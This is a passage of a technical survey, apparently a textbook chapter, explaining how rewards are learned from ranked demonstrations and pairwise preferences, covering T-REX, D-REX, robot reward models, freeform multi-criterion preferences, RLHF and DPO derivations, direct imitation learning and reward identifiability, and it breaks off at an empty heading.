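Keeping a judge available throughout training is inconvenient, particularly for a robot that has to practise for days. T-REX, the method Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collects all the judgements before training. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts thousands of pairs of short pieces from them, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. It then fits a reward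 model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and runs reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, which may still hold beyond the best of them. For example, if runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second are ranked from worst to best, a reward that rises with speed fits the ranking, and training a policy on it will favour speeds above 3. But a reward that peaks at 3.1 metres per second fits the ranking equally well, so success depends on the network happening to generalise in the right way.

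T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. Each game had 12 demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs. The table below lists its scores alongside those of a successor, D-REX, which had different demonstrations. Each score is the best of three training runs, so the table overstates how well both methods typically perform.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
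|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The largest gain was in Q*bert, but it is the weakest evidence of extrapolation, because the learned reward poorly predicted the scores of play better than the demonstrations, and the policy won by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the learned reward tracked the true score beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Hero it failed, and the policy scored nothing.

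These rankings came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also tried having online workers compare the demonstrations, using the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels agreed with the true order for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score, and it beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

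### Rankings from added noise

D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), ranks attempts without a human judge. It clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone worse by replacing a share of its actions with random ones. Attempts with 25% random actions should usually be better than attempts with 50%, so D-REX ranks attempts by their noise level. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX. In the Atari experiments, ten demonstrations and five noise levels with 20 attempts each yielded 4,000 pairs of attempts from different levels.

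Noise can reveal what the demonstrator cared about. If collisions become more frequent as the noise grows, the reward model learns that collisions are bad, and if the colour of the sky stays the same at every noise level, the reward model can ignore it. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. Excluding Q*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole, the average gain over the best demonstration on Atari was 39%. On two simulated robots the gains were 77% and 418%. The size of the 77% gain is uncertain because the scores varied so much between attempts (2,072 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,574).

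Brown and colleagues also proved that a policy is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by more than 2e/(1 − γ), plus a term for imperfect reinforcement learning. Here e is the most the learned reward can be wrong by in any situation, and γ is the discount, the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the gap has to exceed 2 points. The closer the demonstrator is to perfect, the more accurate the learned reward must be for the guarantee to hold.

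Rankings help reduce the error because a reward can make the demonstrator optimal and still rate a poor alternative no higher than a terrible one. For a linear reward, each comparison rules out half of the weight space, as in Sadigh and colleagues' method. If the comparisons were random cuts, seven would be enough to remove 99% of the uncertainty. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make such random cuts in practice, and they use noise levels instead.

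D-REX's weak point is its assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. This held approximately in the games and simulators used to test it, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may fail in more complex tasks. The paper adds that T-REX and D-REX both optimise against a fixed reward, which can be wrong when the policy reaches situations outside the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed in much the same way.

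### One reward model for many robots

Each of these reward models covered only one task, so a new task required new demonstrations or comparisons. Researchers have since started to build general reward models, which take a video of any robot and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot followed the instruction. These general models start from vision-language models, which are networks trained on large collections of images and text.

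In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such models to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The main obstacle was that robot datasets consist mostly of successes. They created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so a video of a robot correctly picking up a cup became an example of failing to open a drawer. They also cut successful videos short to get examples of partial progress.

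Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 attempts, with labels checked by people, and none did well across all tasks. The two models trained on their data came first and fourth, although they are much smaller than many of the others. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, the larger of the two worked better than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human rewards worked better than either. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policy trained on it, which suggests that accuracy matters for training.

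*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces comparisons. A successful demonstration is easy to label, because the robot can be assumed to be halfway through the task when the video is halfway through. This is only approximate, since the labelled progress keeps rising even when the demonstrator pauses. A failed attempt can't be labelled this way, because the robot may have picked up the cup, dropped it and picked it up again. But it can usually be ranked below a success at the same task.

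Robometer therefore trains one network to predict both the progress in each frame and which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. As in D-REX, the comparisons require no new human answers. Some pair an expert's attempt with a failure, some pair the right task with a different one, and others pair a video with a version in which part of it runs backwards. The network outputs the preference separately rather than calculating it from the difference between two progress scores, so the comparisons can improve the scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

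The improvement is still substantial. Liang and colleagues trained their reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. On unfamiliar scenes, they report an average gain of 14% over earlier reward models in ranking attempts correctly, and a relative gain of 32% in distinguishing successful attempts from less successful ones. Robots trained with the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each kind of experiment.

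### Judging on several criteria

A single preference can hide a conflict between criteria. If one robot puts toast on a plate with its gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, a judge has to weigh hygiene against success, and two judges may reasonably disagree. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name criteria, such as speed, carefulness or quality of plating, and give a separate preference on each. A single reward model takes the name of the criterion as input, so it can share what it learns between related names such as "fast" and "speed". For a criterion l, it fits the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred to B, σ(r(A | l) − r(B | l)).

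In the toast task, people made more than 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of videos, or about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because people had to watch each pair only once to make all their judgements about it. This was the only real-world task that tested letting people name their own criteria, since the researchers fixed the criteria beforehand in the other three.

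Torne and colleagues tested their method on four real-world tasks and two simulated ones, with 20 attempts per method in each real-world task. The table gives the real-world success rates. "Single preferences" means one overall judgement per pair, with either the same number of pairs or roughly the same number of judgements as their method. Filtered cloning copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

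| Task | Behaviour cloning | Filtered cloning | Single preferences, same pairs | Single preferences, similar number of judgements | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plating toast | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Folding shorts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
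| Average | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The new method leads filtered cloning, the next best method, by an average of 38 percentage points, and leads the best alternative on each task by an average of 30. The cube task favours the new method by design, because it has a criterion for each bowl, while a single overall preference cannot express which bowl the user wants. Without that task, the averages are 0.73 and 0.40. Twenty attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty about individual tasks. For folding shorts, 0.55 and 0.30 each have a standard error of about 0.1. The overall advantage is too large and consistent to be chance, but its exact size is less certain.

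The simulations help separate the benefit of using several criteria from that of the training method. In one, the robot had to put two objects into the correct containers in the correct order without dropping them. Freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and single preferences 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Freeform preferences had a clear lead in the other simulation, which measured how quickly the robot could place nuts on a peg. The demonstrations for the left peg included fast and slow ones, but those for the right peg were all slow. When asked for a fast placement on the right, which no demonstration had shown, the freeform policy took 253 steps on average, against 392 for single preferences with the same number of judgements.

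### Imitation with a requested score

After all this, the policy in Freeform Preference Learning doesn't learn by reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Torne and colleagues score every recorded attempt on every criterion and add the scores to the instruction. An attempt at plating toast might carry the scores 0.5 for speed, −0.8 for smoothness and −2.1 for hygiene, where 0 is the average of the dataset and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The policy then learns to predict the recorded actions by minimising

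−E[ Σ log π(a | s, l₁, r(τ | l₁), …, l_K, r(τ | l_K)) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the attempt and l₁ to l_K are the criteria. Without the criteria and their scores, this is exactly the behaviour-cloning objective. The comparisons affect the policy only through the numbers in the instruction. When the robot goes to work, the user asks for high scores, and the policy does what the recorded robots did in attempts that scored highly. It then collects new attempts, people compare them, and the training starts again.

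This works because the conditions change which demonstrations the policy copies. By Bayes' rule, the policy that fits the data best satisfies

π(a | s, score) ∝ π_data(a | s) · P(score | s, a),

where π_data is the policy that plain cloning would learn. Suppose that 30% of the recorded attempts use the spatula and 70% the gripper, and that 80% of the spatula attempts but only 10% of the gripper attempts get a high score for hygiene. Plain cloning picks the spatula 30% of the time. With a request for high hygiene, the share rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero in this formula, so anything new has to come from the network's ability to generalise or from the attempts it adds in later rounds.

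The same idea underlies *π*0.6* (2025), which presents a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The company Physical Intelligence trains it from demonstrations, the robot's own experience and human corrections, with no comparisons. A second network, the value function, learns from successes and failures to predict how well an attempt will go and how long it will take. An action's advantage is how much it improves the predicted outcome. If 60 steps seem to remain before the action and only 50 after it, the advantage is high. The method reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label and trains the policy to predict actions given that label. Setting the label to "yes" then prompts the policy for the better kind of action.

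How a policy uses the scores can matter more than how detailed they are. In the two-object task, Torne and colleagues also tested weighted regression on the scores from their own reward model. This method averages the scores into one number and copies high-scoring attempts more heavily. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for conditioning on the separate scores. Conditioning with single preferences reached 79%, so most of the gain in this task came from the conditioning. The advantage-based method reached 17%, but it is poorly suited to a task with few complete successes, and Torne and colleagues report no real-world results for it.

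Conditioning also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which scores to request, and if they request values far above anything in the data, the policy has no examples to follow. The policy can also be conditioned only on criteria used in its training, even though the reward model can take new ones. Contrastive preference learning removes the need to choose scores by training the policy directly on comparisons, but the user then can't ask for a faster or more careful robot without retraining it.

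## Is training a language model on preferences a form of imitation?

Like Ibarz and colleagues in their work on Atari games, language-model developers begin with imitation and then train on human preferences. The preference stage can also resemble imitation, even though people judge responses instead of writing them. At one setting of the KL penalty, the optimal policy favours one response over another exactly as often as the judges do.

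### The three-stage pipeline

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, made the standard procedure widely known. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good sample answers, usually written by people.
2. A program fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses to the same prompt.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model on the learned reward, with a KL penalty whose reference policy is the model from the first stage.

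One important difference between the two datasets is that only the comparisons include examples of what to avoid. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline. The comparison pairs the same apology with a worse answer, which tells the professor that the student was busy and the professor has to deal with it.

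InstructGPT's third stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. Raheja and Pochhi call PPO notoriously unstable, and it needs several copies of the model at once. Much of the later research has tried to get the same result without PPO.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, name two sources of reward for reinforcement learning: preference judgements and verifiers. A verifier is an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a numerical answer with the known solution. Verifiers suit mathematics and code but can't judge whether a reply is tactful. Language models also increasingly act as judges. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used GPT-4o to choose the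 better response for some of their training data and to grade the results. The mathematics of preference training is the same whether the judge is a person or a model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x and a response y, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, E_π[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

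r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

If we put this into the objective, the terms containing π_ref cancel and leave

λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*, which makes the divergence zero. Developers still need reinforcement learning because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

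The formula also shows how the policy relates to the judges. For any two responses A and B, Z(x) cancels, and the policy's odds of A against B are

π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judges' odds of preferring A to B are exp(β(r(A) − r(B))). The policy's odds of producing A rather than B are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by the judges' odds to the power 1/(βλ). Suppose β = 1 and A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, so judges prefer A with probability 0.731. If A and B are the only possible responses, the optimal policy produces A with the following probabilities.

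| λ | Reference policy gives A 0.5 | Reference policy gives A 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 |

With λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy produces each response exactly as often as the judges prefer it. With λ = 0.5 it favours the more popular response more strongly than the judges do, and with λ = 0.1 it almost never produces the response they preferred 27% of the time. With λ above 1, it favours the more popular response less strongly than the judges do. The policy also keeps some of the reference policy's tendencies, as the last column shows, so with λ = 1 it still produces B more often than A, although most judges prefer A.

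In practice, the value of λ at which the policy matches the judges' odds doesn't depend on how noisy the judges are. Developers usually fit the reward model with β set to 1, so the learned reward is already scaled by the judges' true β. A policy trained on that reward matches the judges' odds at λ = 1, and any smaller λ exaggerates them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the expression for r(x, y) above, which describes the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. Let y_w be the response that the judge preferred and y_l the one that lost. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 gives

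P(y_w preferred) = σ( λ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − λ log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The term λ log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training adjusts π to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, which is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. In the two-response example, the formula matches the judges' 0.731 when λ log(π(A)/π(B)) = 1. A then has probability 0.731 under π for λ = 1 and 0.881 for λ = 0.5, as with reinforcement learning.

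DPO resembles behaviour cloning, but cloning the preferred responses would only raise log π(y_w). DPO raises log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), so its gradient also lowers the probability of the losing response. As in fitting a reward model, pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute little to the gradient.

Since the loss depends only on a difference, it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, if the reference policy gives both responses a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%, the loss with λ = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The remaining 1.45 percentage points go to responses that nobody compared, which may be worse than both.

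Small datasets can also make DPO overfit. Judges usually see each pair only once, so one response has won every recorded comparison with the other. No finite difference in reward fits such a record perfectly, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the two probabilities further apart, whatever the value of λ. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, trains the reward difference towards a fixed target instead. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO's loss enforces the KL constraint only at the ideal solution, not throughout training, which makes overfitting easier than with PPO's explicit penalty.

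### What the policy copies

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, treat preference training as the task of learning a probability distribution. They assume that a judge has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers A to B with probability

p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with p* proportional to exp(βr). If every pair has some chance of being compared, a reward model that fits the choices perfectly provably satisfies exp(r) ∝ p*. One could then use p* itself as the policy. DPO combines p* with the starting model π_ref, giving an optimal policy proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/λ).

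In this sense the policy does imitate the judge, but p* is not the distribution of responses that the judge would write. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used its probabilities as p* to choose between sentences. It picked sentences of up to 20 tokens over sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time, even though it hardly ever generated short ones. This happened because every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one. Correcting for length reduced the figure to 5%. A person's writing habits and choices may need different models, even if both reflect the same taste.

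The policy also doesn't have to resemble any particular judge. In another of their examples, one judge likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. Each judge prefers lukewarm coffee to the other's favourite, so a model trained as if all the choices came from one judge learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Similarly, when some simulated judges preferred short sentences and others preferred long ones, the trained model wrote many sentences of medium length.

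Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, make a stronger claim, that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the responses that judges chose. They start with a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) and train it by behaviour cloning on the preferred responses. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one of them is

−r(x, y_w) + log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)),

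where the sum runs over all responses. They then replace π_ref in the sum with a distribution that gives probability one half to y_w and one half to y_l. Apart from another constant, the loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is exactly the loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage, with λ = 1, then turns the result into a policy that can generate text.

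Replacing π_ref is the weak step. If both responses came from the reference policy, the two samples give a rough estimate of the sum, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. More comparisons don't remove this error, because each pair still supplies only two samples.

An example with three possible answers, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, shows the effect. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, β = 1, and judges compare every pair of different answers equally often. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins and the optimal policies of RLHF and of direct imitation learning (DIL), Xiao and colleagues' method.

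| Answer | Share of wins | RLHF, λ = 1 | RLHF, λ = 0.5 | DIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.537 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Middle | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Worst | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

Cloning the chosen responses would reproduce each response's share of the wins. RLHF with λ = 1 produces Dumoulin and colleagues' p*, which matches those shares when there are only two answers but gives the best answer a higher probability when there are more. The difference can be large when there are many answers. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, a response's share of the wins can't be more than twice its reference probability, even if it wins every time. RLHF has no such limit. RLHF at λ = 1 is therefore better described as copying the judges' odds than as copying the responses they chose.

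DIL drops the Bradley–Terry model and aims directly at the distribution of chosen responses. Its main version minimises

−ρ(y_w) + ½ ρ(y_l)², where ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

If y_l were a fair sample from the reference policy, the average loss would be lowest when ρ equals the chosen distribution divided by π_ref, and the policy would copy the chosen responses exactly. Xiao and colleagues instead use the rejected responses as the sample, because they want to make those less likely. Rejected responses are worse than typical ones, and in the example this drives the worst answer's probability to zero. The method's success is then partly due to the judges' rejections, which imitating only the chosen responses would not use.

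In experiments with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the ones the judges had chosen 60% of the time, compared with 58% for DPO. For dialogue, the figures were 65% and 59%. A perfect copy of the chosen responses would score about 50%, so both methods seem to have produced better responses than the ones they supposedly imitate, at least by GPT-4's standards.

DIL also did better than DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A version of Mistral 7B scored 28.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO lowered the score to 21.8%, while DIL raised it to 32.2%. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding scores were 46.3%, 38.7% and 49.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem described above, since DPO made the chosen responses less likely during training and DIL reduced their likelihood least. KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for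 each response, also avoided the loss on Mistral, reaching 36.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also ask why supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses usually works worse than RLHF, if both are imitation. Part of their answer is that the two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π_chosen ‖ π), which grows sharply when the policy gives a low probability to something in the data, so a model that can't fit the data exactly spreads its probability widely. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which grows when the policy produces something that its target rarely produces, so the policy concentrates on the most probable responses. They argue that the two would reach the same solution with complete data and unlimited computing power. In the three-answer example, however, the two methods have different targets even with unlimited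 data, which suggests a further reason for the difference.

### Copying preferences in robot control

DPO treats a whole response as one choice. A robot makes many choices in one attempt at a task, and chance can affect what happens after each. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO's approach to this case by assuming that people judge how far each action falls short of the best behaviour available, instead of adding up rewards.

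Their derivation uses a policy that maximises return plus an entropy bonus of weight λ, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. For such a policy, the advantage A* of an action a in situation s (how much worse it is than following the optimal policy) satisfies

A*(s, a) = λ log π*(a|s).

If people compare clips by their total advantage, a program can therefore put the policy's log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred clip A and a rejected clip B, contrastive preference learning minimises

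−log σ( λ Σ_A γᵗ log π(a|s) − λ Σ_B γᵗ log π(a|s) ),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip and γ is the discount. The sum for clip A is the behaviour-cloning objective, apart from the discount, and the sum for clip B makes the policy unlearn the rejected behaviour. No reward model or reinforcement learning is necessary.

Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons this method recovers the optimal policy, provided that people judge by advantage. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. Such a policy can take the robot into situations that no clip covers, which is the usual problem with imitation learning.

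They tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with camera images as input. They trained policies first by supervised learning and then on preferences, as is done with language models. The method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. The results show that the language-model approach can work for robots, although simulated tasks don't test whether real people's judgements fit the advantage model.

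### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Imitation can also work like preference learning. As in GAIL, a program can learn a reward by contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers, without people comparing any answers.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the DPO loss for this contrast. Swamy and colleagues analysed a simplified version that drops the logistic function and always samples answers from the current policy. Its gradient has one part that makes the demonstration more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning, and another that makes the model's own answers less likely. But the second part averages to zero, because

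Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

On average, the simplified method therefore makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning, so contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers isn't enough on its own to outperform supervised fine-tuning. The proof doesn't cover the logistic version, which did do better in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to apply inverse reinforcement learning to large models. Swamy and colleagues list that work and SPIN among the studies in which interactive training outperformed plain next-word prediction.

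Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, keeps the reward simple enough to inspect. Its discriminator takes only eight features of each answer as input, including length, topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and assigns weights to these features, their squares and their products. PARED keeps refitting the discriminator as the model's answers change.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children. The table gives the win rate, excluding ties, against the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 800 new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

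| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The DPO runs used demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's saved answers as the rejected ones, much like a round of SPIN. They failed when they started from the original model but added 3 points after supervised fine-tuning, compared with nearly 7 for PARED. With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat supervised fine-tuning even when it started from the original model, which suggests that a reward with few features is useful when demonstrations are scarce.

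The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% intervals for DPO and PARED after fine-tuning overlap slightly, and they account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. On another model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED after fine-tuning scored 62%, but directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings scored 76%. Those ratings came from a larger language model, so the reward reflects that model's judgements of quality as well as the demonstrations.

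The choice of features mattered as much as the method. Demonstrations tended to be longer than the model's answers, so when the discriminator stayed fixed after its first fit, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and its win rate fell to 58%. Either refitting the discriminator or removing length from the features stopped this growth. With length removed, even training from the original model reached a win rate of 85%, higher than that of supervised fine-tuning.

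### Why an explicit reward can still help

If RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, training a separate reward model seems unnecessary. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and answers that the policy generates add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove a precise version of this argument. Any policy defines a reward for a response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. If the available reward models can represent exactly the rewards that the available policies define, and training finds the best solution at each stage, then fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

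In practice, fitting a reward model first works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a policy with DPO on human comparisons, and fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. For each prompt they then generated 25 summaries, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. They kept the optimiser and its settings the same, so only the data changed. With GPT-4o as the judge, this online training did better than offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

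The usual argument for training a model on its own outputs is that the model learns to recover from its mistakes. That helps a robot that drifts off course, but Swamy and colleagues doubt that it explains the gain for language models, since a language model can't normally go back and delete a bad sentence. Another explanation is that offline methods need comparisons covering nearly everything a policy might produce, while online methods need to cover only what a good policy would produce. Raheja and Pochhi treat this difference in coverage as fundamental. Swamy and colleagues think it contributes but can't be the whole explanation, partly because their online and offline runs differed despite using the same form of regularisation.

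They also tested whether the extra generated data makes the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results. The reward model also didn't seem to depend on unusually varied training data, because online training still helped when all the comparisons were between summaries from one model.

Their preferred explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, a few successful routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn the right direction in every square. If the reward model learns a simple rule from the comparisons, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO has to search all possible policies. DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the probability of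 the next word has to reflect everything that could follow it.

Several results fit this explanation. Separate reward models predicted unseen judgements better than rewards built from a policy's probabilities, even though both had the same starting point and data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was not clearly better. One would expect this if judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

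Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The other scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. To score summaries this way, a reward model would have to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Online training did not improve results on this task.

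The ROUGE-L result is stronger evidence than the result for two-word summaries, which may leave little room for improvement by any method. Another round of offline DPO slightly raised the ROUGE-L score, so the policy had not reached its limit. But all these tests used small models and one kind of task. Also, if the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear with enough human comparisons, but it stayed about the same across every dataset size that Swamy and colleagues tried.

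## How much of a reward can demonstrations and comparisons determine?

Even with unlimited human data and a correct model of how people choose, a learner may be unable to recover the reward, because different rewards can produce exactly the same data. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever a perfect demonstrator does. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind, together with the model of choice, would determine it.

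### Rewards that fit the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into data. For demonstrations, f(r) is the behaviour of someone whose reward is r, and for comparisons it is the probability of each answer. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same data for both, and the division of all rewards into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which reward in that group is the true one.

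Whether this matters depends on the intended use. Let g be the function that turns a reward into the thing we want from it, such as its optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards r and r′,

f(r) = f(r′) implies g(r) = g(r′).

If a learned reward is ten times as large as the true one, the best way to load a dishwasher is the same under both. But if the designer later subtracts the cost of electricity from the learned reward, that cost will have only a tenth of the weight it should.

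By the same test, one source of data is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other does, and some that the other doesn't.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, changes the rewards of individual steps but never changes which policies are optimal. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be zero wherever the task ends. The new reward for a step from s to s′ by action a is

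r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Suppose a robot can carry a cup from the kitchen straight to the table, or go through the hall to pick up a tray first. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 3 for the kitchen, 5 for the hall and 0 for the table.

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to table | 1 | 0 − 3 | −2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 3 | 1.5 |
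| Hall to table | 2 | 0 − 5 | −3 |

The direct route's return changes from 1 to −2, and the hall route's return changes from 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to 1.5 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.2. Both fall by 3, the potential of the kitchen, so the hall route is still better by 0.8. For any potentials, the return of any route falls by the potential of its starting room, because each step cancels the potential that the previous step added.

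### What each kind of data determines

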